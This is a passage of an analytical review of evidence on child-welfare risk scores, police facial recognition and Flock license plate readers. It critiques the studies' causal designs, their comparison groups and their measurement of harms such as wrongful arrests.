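| Hispanic children | −1.2 (0.4) | −1.2 (0.6) | +1.3 (0.6) |
| Repeat confirmations within 12 months, all children | +1.3 (0.1) | +1.3 (0.1) | +1.3 (0.1) |

Agencies confirm maltreatment in about one in five investigations, so a fall of 0.8 percentage points is a relative fall of about 4%, or eight fewer confirmations per 1,000 investigations.

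The evidence that the effect differs by race is weak. Eiermann reports a significant fall in confirmations for Black and Hispanic children and none for White children. But the fall for Black children is only 0.3 points larger than the fall for White children, with a standard error of about 0.4, and the fall for Hispanic children is 0.7 points larger, with a standard error of 0.5. Neither difference is statistically significant. The effect for Black children also disappears when the analysis excludes the months next to adoption. In that check, confirmations for White children rose by 1.0 point, which is hard to reconcile with an overall fall of 0.8.

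The false date raises a further doubt about the result for Hispanic children. Their confirmation rate rose by 1.3 points in the year before adoption and fell by 1.2 in the year after, ending about where it started. The tools may have caused the fall, or the rate may have returned to normal after an unusually high year.

Repeat confirmations rose by 1.3 points at the real adoption date and by the same amount at the false one, so the rise can't be attributed to the tools. Eiermann also advises caution about it. He found no evidence that the tools reduced repeat confirmations, although that is one of their main purposes. But because the analysis showed an effect at the false date, it could also have missed a real one.

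### High-risk children and differences between counties

The companies that supply the tools keep their scores confidential, so Eiermann trained a substitute model on similar counties without such tools and used it to sort the children into ten equal groups by risk. Confirmations rose by 2.1 points in the highest group, fell by 1.3 in the second-lowest, and changed little in most of the others.

He inferred from this pattern that the tools increased confirmations among poor children. Children in the highest group were 2.2 times as likely as those in the lowest to come from families on public assistance, but he did not report a separate estimate for those families.

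The ten estimates average +0.3 points, which also conflicts with the overall estimate of −0.8. The groups need not contribute equally, but the two lowest would have to supply nearly 90% of the cases to produce a fall that large. The estimates evidently depend on whether he matched children within risk groups or across the whole sample.

Effects varied between counties, and the variation was not significantly related to population, caseload, poverty or funding. Some of the variation must be due to chance. In a county with 1,000 investigations a year and a confirmation rate of 20%, chance alone typically changes the rate by about 1.8 percentage points between two years, which is more than twice the average effect.

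Staff may also use the scores differently. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decided which of 207 hotline reports to investigate. Some of the reports came with a score. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. A high score changed their decision only twice.

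### What is lost without comparison counties

Eiermann excluded counties that never adopted a tool because he judged that parallel trends would not hold. He argues that adoption was not random and that these counties differed in the families they investigated, their caseloads and their guidelines. Most of these are differences in level, which would bias a difference-in-differences estimate only if they also made confirmation rates change at different speeds. An event study could have tested for this, but he does not report one.

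Without comparison counties, the estimate relies on a stronger assumption that, without the tool, confirmation rates would have followed a straight line apart from the effects of poverty, funding and caseload. Suppose other causes reduce confirmations by 0.07 points a month. The midpoints of the two 12-month windows are a year apart, so the rate falls by 0.84 points between them, as much as the estimated effect. The trend line removes this fall if it is steady, but if it begins around the time the tool arrives, the tool's estimated effect includes much of it. The regression also fits one line for all counties, so it can't fully correct for a state whose rate was already falling faster than the others.

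A comparison group would remove the effects of any national change. For example, in 2018, in the middle of the rollout, Congress passed the Family First Prevention Services Act, which changed federal funding for child welfare. Eiermann controlled for this law in some versions of the discontinuity analysis, but he could not control for changes he did not know about.

Matching each county's cases only with its own earlier ones does have two advantages. It avoids comparisons between states, which define and record maltreatment differently and would distort the estimate if they changed their rules. It also avoids using early adopters as comparisons for late ones, the practice that causes the sign errors in the standard regression.

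Researchers could keep much of this advantage by comparing early-adopting states with states that had not adopted yet. If confirmations fell from 20.0% to 19.2% of investigations in a state that adopted in 2016, and from 18.0% to 17.5% over the same months in states that adopted in 2018, the estimated effect would be −0.8 − (−0.5) = −0.3 percentage points. No state adopted after January 2019, so researchers would need places that never adopted to estimate effects after that date. Eiermann had already matched each of his 121 counties with the most similar non-adopting county to train his risk model, and those matches would have been natural candidates.

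Other researchers have made similar comparisons with the same national data. Keo used 15.7 million reports from 2004 to 2019 to study the staggered adoption of a reform that gives lower-risk families an alternative to a full investigation. *Routinized Deference* (2025) applied a stacked difference-in-differences to hotline screening tools and found that after adoption, confirmation rates fell by about 15%, with parallel declines for White and non-white children, and investigations took about a week longer. The working paper attributes the drop in confirmation rates to staff who defer to the software under time pressure, but the Douglas County transcripts suggest that staff there seldom deferred to it. A lower confirmation rate could also mean that agencies wrongly accused fewer parents.

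### Eight states, not 121 independent decisions

Counties in the same state generally started using the tools at the same time, because the state pays for and supplies them. The 121 counties therefore represent roughly eight adoption decisions, plus a few local exceptions, and a change in a state's child protection budget affects all its counties at once.

Suppose a state's confirmation rate typically changes by 2 points from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to software. The average change across eight states would then typically differ from zero by 2/√8 = 0.7 points, almost as much as the estimated effect. Eiermann's standard error of 0.2 points would be right only if state rates typically changed by less than 0.6 points a year. He used clustered standard errors but does not state whether the clusters were matched groups, counties or states. This matters because repeat confirmations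 rose at the false date by 13 times their standard error of 0.1, even though no county adopted a tool then.

Confirmations fell by 0.5 points in the counties that used Eckerd's tool and by 1.6 points in the counties that used other tools. All the counties with other tools were in New York, so other changes there could explain the gap.

The national file omits the names of counties with fewer than 1,000 reports a year to protect children's privacy. This reduced the sample from the 335 counties that had used such tools to 121, so the results may not apply to small rural counties. Including the other 214 counties would make the sample more representative but would add very few independent adoption decisions.

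### The hotline score in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the best-known American tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, at its hotline. The tool predicts the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years and shows hotline staff a score from 1 to 20. If the score is above 17 and a child in the report is 16 or younger, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception. According to Allegheny County (2024), investigators and later caseworkers never see the score.

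The tool informs decisions only on reports of neglect and similar concerns, because state law requires an investigation of every abuse report. All neglect reports became subject to it at once, so the county has no untreated group for this decision either. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) instead compares the change for reports about Black children with the change for reports about White children. Because the tool affected both groups, this difference-in-differences measures only whether the tool affected them differently.

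Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) found that the tool reduced the racial gap in screening by 31%, based on 79,725 reports. This published figure replaces the 19% in the 2023 draft. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child, and the gap shrank by 3.3 points afterward. Among reports with the same score, the gap was 6.4 points and shrank by 3.1.

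In the simplest version of the regression, the racial gap in investigation rates narrowed because the rate fell by 4.0 points for reports about Black children and by only 0.7 for those about White children. For reports with scores of 18 to 20, the gap started at 9.2 points and shrank by 6.0, while investigations became more common. The default to investigate high-scoring reports probably explains much of this. The reduction lasted only in this group. Across all reports, the gap fell sharply in the first year and then partly reopened.

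To estimate the tool's effect on later decisions, Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse reports as an untreated comparison group. They subtracted the change in the racial gap in removals among abuse reports from the change among neglect reports. They estimate that the tool reduced the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or 48%, but this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Two of the three researchers built the tool under contract with the county.

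The researchers know of no other change to screening or investigation that coincided with the tool. The county's own evaluators were less sure. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) relied on trends over time and suggested that screening became more accurate, mainly for White children. Their 2023 evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, noted that reports the tool did not affect had changed too, so simultaneous policy changes may explain part of the result. Similarly, the published article shows that among abuse reports about White children, the share of investigations that substantiated nothing rose from 79% to 88%, although the tool played no part in the decision to investigate them.

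### What one county can and cannot show

Data from Allegheny County had detail that a national file lacks, so researchers could calculate the score each earlier report would have received, compare individual hotline workers and follow children into foster care. They found that the racial gap varied less between workers after the county adopted the tool.

A county that adopts a tool everywhere on one day makes one adoption decision, however many reports it handles. Advocates often overlook this. FREOPP, a think tank that favors wider use of the tools, associates Allegheny County's tool with a 23% reduction in child deaths and near-deaths. Without a comparison, this figure includes the effects of every other change in the county, and deaths and near-deaths are rare enough that their number can vary a lot by chance.

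A county can avoid the problem by showing the score to only some staff or in only some cases. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors saw the score during some investigations, the same stage that Eiermann studied. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest risk and changed little for others, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. There was no evidence that racial disparities widened. The trial supports Eiermann's finding that agencies intervene more with high-risk children, but their later outcomes were more favorable than in his study.

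Other counties have had different results. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomized trial in Colorado with a sample of 4,681, found that giving staff the score reduced hospitalizations for child injuries by 29%. In a large western county, a technical fault hid the score from staff in afternoon meetings but not in morning ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared the two and found that staff investigated fewer low-risk reports when they had the score. The score had no effect on higher-risk reports, and the effects it did have faded over time.

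These designs isolate the score's effect in one county much better than a before-and-after comparison. They may understate it if staff apply what they learn from the scores to cases without one, and they don't show how another agency would respond. Allegheny's default to investigate gives its score more influence than one that staff can ignore. Even in one county, the effect may change as staff leave. Cheng, in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that less experienced hotline workers made decisions closer to the score than senior colleagues who had done the job before the tool arrived.

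## Police facial recognition and two opposite findings

Child protection scores concern families that the agency is already investigating, but facial recognition can bring a person with no connection to a crime into the investigation, because the software proposes the suspects. Two studies of police use, which share some researchers, reached opposite findings. One found wider racial disparities in arrests in cities whose police used the technology. The other found fewer homicides in cities that adopted it and no added racial disparity in arrests for violent crime.

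### From a video still to a wrongful arrest

Police start with a "probe" image, often a frame from a security camera. The software turns the face into a list of numbers, compares that list with the lists for stored photographs, and gives each comparison a similarity score. An analyst reviews the photographs with the highest scores and passes any likely match to a detective.

A search can produce a convincing candidate even if the culprit's photograph isn't in the database. If the software wrongly declares a match in one of every million comparisons between different people, a search of 5 million photographs will return five innocent people on average. Poor images add to the errors, and *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) lists movement, camera placement, lighting, pose and facial expression among the causes.

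Detectives often check a match by showing a witness the candidate's photograph alongside several others. This check is weaker than it seems because the software picked the candidate for his resemblance to the person on the video, and the witness may pick him for the same reason. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that such follow-up steps can compound the original error.

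Robert Williams's case in Detroit followed this pattern. After a 2018 theft from Shinola, a downtown store, the software returned his photograph as a possible match. Police then showed six photographs to a Shinola employee who had not been present at the theft and had seen the thief only on video, BridgeDetroit reports. The employee picked Williams, who spent a night in custody. When Williams held the stills up to his face, an officer said the computer must have gotten it wrong, according to *The Face of Criminality*, a law review article.

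Detroit police misidentified two more people after face recognition searches. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering both arms, unlike the suspect in the 2019 case. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* recounts that police arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for 11 hours. Williams, Oliver and Woodruff are all Black. Detroit's rules had allowed police to treat a match only as a lead since 2019, but this did not prevent Woodruff's arrest. In 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit and agreed that police would no longer put someone in a lineup because of a match alone.

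### Two studies of arrests and crime

Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, compared 1,136 US cities in a single year, 2016. They used propensity scores. A city's propensity score is its estimated probability of using face recognition, given characteristics such as its population and police force. Weighting by these scores makes users and non-users resemble each other on the recorded characteristics. Their models were also "doubly robust", which means that they combined the weights with a regression that predicts arrests. One standard version takes the average, over all cities, of

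m₁(X) − m₀(X) + D(Y − m₁(X))/e(X) − (1 − D)(Y − m₀(X))/(1 − e(X)).

Here X stands for the recorded characteristics, e(X) for the propensity score, and m₁(X) and m₀(X) for the predicted arrest rates with and without face recognition. The first two terms are the regression's estimate of the effect, and the other two correct it using the regression's errors. The estimate is right if either the propensity model or the regression is right. But both models use the same X, so the method doesn't protect against unrecorded differences between cities.

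Johnson and colleagues found that face recognition went with higher arrest rates for Black residents and lower rates for White residents, mainly among adults.

The later study, *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), follows 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It uses a difference-in-differences regression with multiway fixed effects (several sets of constants). Rates of homicide and felony violence fell in adopting cities relative to the others, and the researchers found no sign of over-policing or added racial disparity in arrests for violent offenses.

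| | Johnson and colleagues | *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,136 | 268 |
| Period | 2016 | 1997–2020 |
| Comparison | Between similar cities in one year | Between changes over time |
| Arrests studied for disparity | All | Violent offenses |
| Must assume | No unrecorded differences that affect arrests | Parallel trends |
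| Result for disparity | Wider | No increase |

The researchers' public statements changed with their results. In a 2023 piece in Scientific American, they urged police to examine their methods to keep the technology from worsening racial disparities. In a later op-ed, Johnson and Johnson wrote that "when applied responsibly, facial recognition saves lives."

### Why the results can differ

One possible reason is that the cities that bought face recognition already had a consistently wider racial gap in arrests than the others. A single-year comparison would count that difference as harm unless the cities' recorded characteristics explained it, while difference-in-differences would subtract it.

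The lower arrest rate for White residents is a hint that something like this happened. A tool that proposes suspects should lead to more arrests, and it is hard to see why police using it would arrest fewer White people unless it drew officers away from other work. Thaddeus Johnson, the lead researcher, told Georgia State University's *Crime and Punishment* that "we can only speculate" about the causes. The possibilities he listed include uneven deployment in Black neighborhoods, mental shortcuts by officers, and more intensive enforcement in forces that buy technology. That enforcement may have started before the purchase, in which case face recognition didn't cause it.

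Lasting differences between cities could explain the unfavorable result for arrests. The later study removes those differences, but if cities bought face recognition in the same years that they hired officers and installed cameras, the fall in homicide could be due to the officers and cameras rather than the software.

Both results could also be right, because they concern different arrests. Police have more discretion over minor offenses. *Heterogeneous causal effects of neighborhood policing in New York City* (2020), another staggered-adoption study, uses violent offenses to measure crime because records of minor offenses reflect police priorities more than actual crime. If violent offenses account for 50 of every 1,000 arrests, the disparity could widen among the other 950 without affecting the later study's measure.

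This explanation holds only if police use face recognition for minor offenses, and forces differ on whether they do. Detroit's policy limits searches to violent crimes and home invasions, so any disparity the matches cause there should show up largely in arrests for violent crime. Other forces have no such limit. In Florence, Kentucky, a match led to the arrest of an innocent man for check fraud.

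The samples also differ. Cities with usable records for 24 years are probably larger than the typical city among the 1,136, and their police may use the software differently. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 54 of the 268 cities had face recognition by 2020. With so few adopters, detecting no increase in disparity is weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be with several hundred.

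### The larger benefit among early adopters

Violence fell more in cities that adopted face recognition earlier in the study period. The researchers suggest that the benefits grow over time, but the same pattern could arise if early adopters differed from later ones in other ways.

Suppose one group of cities adopted in 2005 and another in 2018. If the software cut homicide by 1% in the first year, 2% in the second, 3% in the third and so on, the average reduction through 2020 would be 8.5% in the early group and 2% in the late group. A constant effect of 8.5% in the early cities and 2% in the late ones, perhaps because the early cities had more cameras, would give the same averages. Comparing the groups at the same time since adoption would distinguish the two cases. In the third year, growing effects would give 3% in both groups, while constant effects would give 8.5% in the early group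 and 2% in the late group. Even then, a difference would not prove that the software worked better in the early cities, because homicide there may have been falling faster anyway.

The weighting problem in the standard regression is a third possibility, but it is unlikely to have reversed the sign here. About 20% of the cities had face recognition in 2020, so if all cities count equally and the regression has no other controls, a city could get a negative weight only if it had the system for more than 80% of the 24 years, which means adopting it by about 2000.

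The problem could still widen the gap between early and late adopters. If the software is still reducing homicide in the early cities, using them as comparisons makes the late adopters' improvement look too small. The 214 cities without the technology should keep this bias modest, but only a re-estimate can show how large it is. The researchers report tests of parallel trends and robustness, but their abstract doesn't mention an estimator designed for staggered adoption. Nobody appears to have used one to re-estimate the results for the 268 cities and published the findings.

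The closest attempt uses different data and studies bans instead of adoption. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, compares eight Massachusetts cities that banned police face recognition between 2019 and 2021 with other cities in the state. If the technology reduces crime, a ban should increase it. An ordinary difference-in-differences regression showed no significant change in robbery, assault or most kinds of theft. Vandalism rose by about 4 incidents a month per 100,000 residents, but this was significant only at the 10% level. Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator gave similarly ambiguous results.

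These results are too imprecise to contradict the 268-city study. The 95% confidence interval for robbery runs from 1.07 fewer to 1.04 more a month per 100,000 residents, in cities that averaged 2.58 before the bans. A ban could have changed robbery by 40% in either direction without Taliaferro detecting it. He did not study homicide. Another undergraduate thesis, Gao's *A Quantitative Analysis on Impact of Facial Recognition Technology on Chicago Crime* (2021), compared homicide in Chicago and Milwaukee and found no link with the technology. With only one adopting city and one comparison city, though, a local change in either could hide an effect or look like one.

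### Owning a system and using it

Both studies compare cities according to whether their police had face recognition, which is a poor measure of how often they used it. Detroit bought its system in 2017 for $1 million, and the number of searches has changed greatly since then.

| Year | Face recognition searches by Detroit police |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 |
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
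| 2025 | 9 |

The number of searches fell by 91% between 2023 and 2025, to nine, and only one of those nine produced a lead. The police attribute the decline to the rules that followed the Williams settlement. A regression that codes adoption as 0 or 1 gives 2021 and 2025 the same value.

Using contracts to date adoption could be worse. Detroit says it has paid no face recognition vendor since 2022, so its contracts would suggest it had stopped by 2023, when its officers ran 100 searches. Today it can request searches from the Michigan State Police, who also run them for other local forces. In Massachusetts, any police department could ask the state transportation department to search its license photographs. When Boston banned the technology, it claimed its police had never used it, but the ACLU obtained records showing that detectives had used it many times. Police can even act on a match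 from a private company's security system, an issue in a lawsuit in Reno, Nevada (Burt, 2026, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*).

Errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller. Suppose face recognition cuts a crime by 10% wherever police use it. If 70% of the recorded adopters start using it, and 20% of the recorded non-adopters start at the same time through a state agency, the estimated fall is only about 10% × (0.7 − 0.2) = 5%. Estimates of harm shrink in the same way, so a finding of no added disparity could partly reflect hidden use in the comparison cities.

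The number of searches also affects how plausible it is that matches caused the effects in either study. Of Detroit's 115 searches in 2020, 67 concerned aggravated assaults and only three concerned murders. About 60% of all searches returned a possible match, or roughly 69 people. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* reports that New Orleans police ran 13 searches in the nine months from October 2022, which led to five possible identifications and no arrests. These numbers are too small to noticeably change a whole city's arrest rate, or to reduce its homicide rate by catching killers.

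Face recognition could also deter crime if people knew that police were using it and believed that police would identify them. Some forces may search far more often than Detroit's, which would make larger effects plausible. To find out, researchers would need the number of searches in each city and year.

A study could compare heavy and light users of face recognition, but police choose how much to search. If they search more when violence rises, face recognition will appear to increase violence. The comparison also assumes that light users would have had the same results as heavy users if they had searched as much. Detroit's decline in searches is useful because a legal settlement seems to have caused most of it, rather than a change in crime. But Detroit is one city, and its violent crime may have changed for other reasons after 2023.

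### Harms too rare for a city's statistics

The ACLU knows of at least 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested because of a false facial recognition match. A Washington Post investigation covered eight such cases, and seven of the people were Black, according to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025). Angela Lipps, a grandmother, was babysitting four children in Tennessee when US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025. She spent about six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

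No study of arrest rates could detect these wrongful arrests. In a city with 20,000 arrests a year, chance alone typically changes the total by about 140, while a wrongful arrest adds only one. The statistics also record it as an ordinary arrest, so an analyst who treats arrests as a sign of effective policing would count it as a success. Crime rates would not reveal it either, because arresting an innocent person does not add a crime. The 268-city study could therefore be right about homicide and disparity and still miss every wrongful arrest in its sample.

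Mengesha and colleagues point out that the number of reported incidents depends on how often people use a system, how often each use causes harm, and how often anyone reports the harm. They consider the trend in wrongful arrests impossible to classify because nobody has counted police facial recognition searches nationwide. Detroit accounts for three of the 14 known cases but only about 0.2% of the US population. Its police may have made more mistakes, or lawyers and journalists may have looked harder for cases there.

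Detroit police ran 388 searches in the five years in the table, and one led to a known wrongful arrest, Woodruff's. With a single case, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of known wrongful arrests runs from about 1 in 15,000 searches to 1 in 70. That range is too wide to tell whether stricter rules made each search safer, and it doesn't account for wrongful arrests that never became public. A rate per arrest would be more informative, but Detroit police say they have no data on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction.

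Measuring this harm requires a record of each case from the facial recognition search until the case ends. It would include the probe image, the candidates, the evidence police gathered before the arrest, the time the person spent in custody, and the reason for any dropped charges. Charges and warrants alone are not enough, because prosecutors drop charges for many reasons and a warrant application may not explain how police found the suspect. In the Florence case, prosecutors dropped the charges after Alain Vizcay Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed in November 2026, writing that there was "good reason" to think that a full account of the identification would have prevented the warrant.

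Detroit agreed in the Williams settlement to audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The police say the audit is complete, but they had no summary of its findings ready when BridgeDetroit asked for one. Such an audit could count wrongful arrests that never led to a lawsuit. To estimate the technology's effect, researchers would also need to count mistaken-identity arrests in cities without it, because witnesses pick out the wrong person there too.

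## License plate readers in 216 police agencies

Researchers know much more precisely when police began using license plate readers than when they began using facial recognition. Flock Safety, the leading American supplier, gave criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams installation records that show when each of 216 police agencies switched on its first camera. Mourtgos and Adams compared these agencies with others that had no Flock cameras. In their 2026 working paper, *Automated License Plate Readers, Vehicle Theft, and Clearance*, they estimated that vehicle theft fell by about 11% in the first year. They did not study harm to drivers, and the 11% estimate is less certain than it looks.

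### From a plate to an armed stop

A fixed reader is a camera on a pole beside the road. Its software turns each photographed plate into text and compares it with a "hot list", which includes stolen cars and cars linked to crimes or missing people. If a plate matches, the system alerts officers. It also stores the photographs, so police can later look up where a car has been or search for cars of a certain make and color.

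A misread plate matters only if the wrong reading matches a plate on the list. Flock claims that its cameras capture 93 of every 100 plates correctly. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) points out that, at 20 billion readings a month, this implies more than a billion errors a month. Most of these have no consequence. In Toledo, Ohio, however, a camera read a 7 as a 2, and officers held an innocent driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours.

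The list can also be wrong. In California, a stolen car stays on the state's list until the agency that entered it removes it, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General in *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). If the agency recovers the car but forgets to remove it, the owner is driving a car still listed as stolen. Los Angeles officers must try to verify an alert before they stop anyone, but the alert does not immediately show why the plate is listed. They often make a "high-risk" stop, which means calling for backup and air support and ordering the driver out of the car.

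Such errors are common among the alerts that officers act on. In August and September 2025, Los Angeles officers recovered stolen vehicles after 337 alerts. In another 161 cases, nearly a third of the 498 total, the camera had read the plate correctly but the car was not stolen. These alerts came from cameras inside patrol cars, but a wrong list entry causes false alerts from pole-mounted cameras too. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* counts all 161 as stops, but the police did not document what officers did after alerts fully enough to confirm this. In Oak Park, Illinois, the only place the Institute for Justice found that regularly publishes its errors, data problems led police to release the driver in a third or more of stops prompted by Flock alerts.

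The institute has collected 37 incidents involving fixed readers since 2018. It analyzed the first 27 and attributed about a third to machine misreads and the rest to officers' mistakes. Officers pointed guns at innocent people in nearly two-thirds of the cases, though journalists are more likely to report a stop at gunpoint than one where no gun is drawn.

Some wrongful stops that follow an alert are not caused by the cameras. Police in Minnesota stopped a car reviewer because another police department had wrongly listed his test car as stolen. According to a statement quoted in FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*, an officer who checked the plate by hand would have received the same wrong information. But the cameras check far more plates than officers can, so they lead to more stops based on wrong entries.

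### Comparing agencies with and without Flock

Mourtgos and Adams combined Flock's installation dates from 2017 to 2023 with the monthly crime reports that agencies send to the FBI. In City Journal, they say the comparison group had about 1,800 agencies of similar population. West (2026), in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft*, counts 3,108 agencies without Flock, which probably includes agencies outside the population range. West works for the Institute for Justice, which is suing two cities over plate readers, but his main criticisms are based on their paper's own tables.

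Mourtgos and Adams compared adopters only with agencies in the same population range that had not yet installed Flock cameras or never did. As with Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator, agencies that already have the cameras don't serve as comparisons, so an effect that grows over time can't reverse the sign of the estimate. Only 168 of the 216 adopters have data from both before and after their first camera. The median agency started with 6 cameras and had 23 after a year.

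| Outcome in the year after the first camera | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Vehicle thefts | −11% |
| Ratio of vehicle thefts to other property crime | −5.2% |
| Clearance rate (share of vehicle thefts that led to an arrest) | +15.9% |
| Median recovery time, recovered vehicles only | −0.28 days |
| Recovery measured over all stolen vehicles | No detectable improvement |

Some comparison agencies probably had readers from other suppliers. About 40% of US agencies used some kind of plate reader in 2022, according to Police Chief Magazine's *From Patrol Cars to Poles*. An agency that had them throughout the study is still a fair comparison if the readers' effect was stable. If an agency installed them partway through and they reduced its thefts, the estimated benefit of Flock is too small.

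### Changes that began before the cameras

The clearance rate began to rise three months before the recorded date of the first camera. Mourtgos and Adams list four possible reasons. Police may have done preparatory work, the recorded date may be wrong, or the agency may have tried out pilot cameras. In these three cases the cameras caused the rise, but the study dates their adoption too late. The agency may also have bought the cameras as part of a wider campaign against car theft, which would have led to more arrests anyway. Mourtgos and Adams say their data can't distinguish these explanations. Flock should have the date on which each camera first read a plate, which would at least reveal wrong dates and unrecorded pilots.

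West points out that thefts had already been falling relative to the comparison agencies in each of the four months before the first camera. Mourtgos and Adams do not mention this in their City Journal article. Agencies may have bought cameras when theft was unusually high and about to fall. Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026) adds that a social media craze for stealing Kias and Hyundais may have made thefts rise and fall at different times in different places.

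The ratio of vehicle thefts to other property crime is more reliable because it followed similar trends in both groups before the cameras, but it fell by only 5.2%. If an agency's vehicle thefts fall from 100 to 89 while its other property crimes stay at 400, the ratio falls by 11%. For the ratio to fall by only 5.2%, other property crimes must also drop, to about 376. About half of the decline in theft may therefore reflect a general decline in crime, unless the cameras also deterred burglars who drive to their targets. The two estimates may also weight agencies differently. The Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* reports no statistically significant change in other property crime.

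Reason reports that the 11% figure appears only when agencies with more thefts are given more weight, and that there is no statistically significant change when agencies are weighted equally or by population. Suppose one city's thefts fall from 1,000 to 880 while nine towns with 20 thefts each see no change. Total thefts fall by 10%, but the average agency's fall by only 1.2%. The total is the right figure for estimating how many thefts the cameras prevent nationally. The average is more relevant to a small town deciding whether to buy them, and this study gives such a town little reason to expect a benefit.

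### The vendor's earlier regression

Flock Safety had already published its own estimate in *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?*, based on 123 usable responses to a customer survey from April to June 2023. In a regression, one additional camera per officer was associated with a 9.1% higher clearance rate. For a force of 50 officers, that means 50 more cameras, over twice as many as the median agency in the newer study had after a year. Flock extrapolated from the survey to all its customers and concluded that its technology helps solve 700,000 crimes a year, or 10% of reported crime in the United States.

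Every agency in that survey was a Flock customer, and Flock surveyed them only once. The regression therefore includes no places without the system and no data from before agencies adopted it. Agencies with many cameras per officer may have solved more crimes even before they had the cameras, and satisfied customers may have been more willing to reply. The 700,000 also includes crimes that police would have solved without Flock.

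Mourtgos and Adams have stronger evidence than the survey because they observed agencies before and after adoption, subtracted the change elsewhere and used crime reports instead of customers' answers. Because their study covers the months before adoption, West could see a weakness in it, which is that thefts were already falling. The survey has no earlier data that could reveal such a problem.

Flock employees carried out the earlier study, with two academics overseeing it, and the company advertised the result in a press release. 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* reports that one of the academics, Johnny Nhan, later said he would have done things "much differently" and that police departments' information was too varied and incomplete for meaningful analysis. Flock says it did not fund the newer study or influence its results. But it supplied the installation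 dates on which the study depends, and it promotes the 11% figure in its *Independent Study* (2026).

Earlier research offers little support for a large effect on theft. Mourtgos and Adams cite two randomized experiments in which readers mounted on patrol cars did not reduce theft, although the one in Arizona led to more arrests and recoveries. *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) covers a fixed network of nearly 100 readers in Charlotte, North Carolina. Police there seemed to solve more car thefts and robberies in areas with more cameras, but the Reason Foundation notes that the improvement could not be distinguished from chance after adjusting for differences between cases.

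### When the police record the outcome

The police who use the cameras also record the thefts and arrests used to measure the cameras' success. The clearance rate is especially vulnerable because the same department records both the thefts and the clearances. In 2023, police cleared 8.2% of vehicle thefts by arrest, or 82 in every 1,000. If thefts fall by 11%, to 890, and police still make 82 arrests, the clearance rate rises to 9.2%, an increase of 12%. Most of the estimated 15.9% rise could come from the fall in thefts, with only two or three additional arrests accounting for the rest. This assumes that both estimates apply to the same agencies with the same weights.

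If the department recorded fewer thefts, the clearance rate would also rise. Officers also decide whether to record an arrest as vehicle theft or as a lesser offense, and a department that has to justify an expensive contract has a reason to follow up such cases more carefully. Theft counts are harder to distort because owners usually need a police report to claim on their insurance. Researchers could compare theft counts with insurers' figures and check arrests against court records. Gaps in crime reporting are a separate problem, and these gaps may also change when a department installs new systems.

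Police assessments of the tool itself are even less reliable. Flock reports that more than 40% of the nearly 700 agencies it surveyed said its technology was involved in recovering at least half of their stolen vehicles. But Mourtgos and Adams found no overall improvement in recovery. They explain that most recovered vehicles are found by their owners, or are found abandoned or crashed. A camera can therefore be involved in a recovery that would have happened without it.

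### Thieves who move to the next town

A difference-in-differences estimate is biased if the cameras push car thefts into a town in the comparison group. In an invented example, every town would have had 100 thefts a month without the cameras. The cameras reduce thefts by 10 a month in each town that installs them, but 6 of those 10 happen in a neighboring town instead.

| Thefts per month in an average town | Before | After | Change |
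|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with cameras | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Neighboring towns | 100 | 106 | +6 |
| Distant towns | 100 | 100 | 0 |

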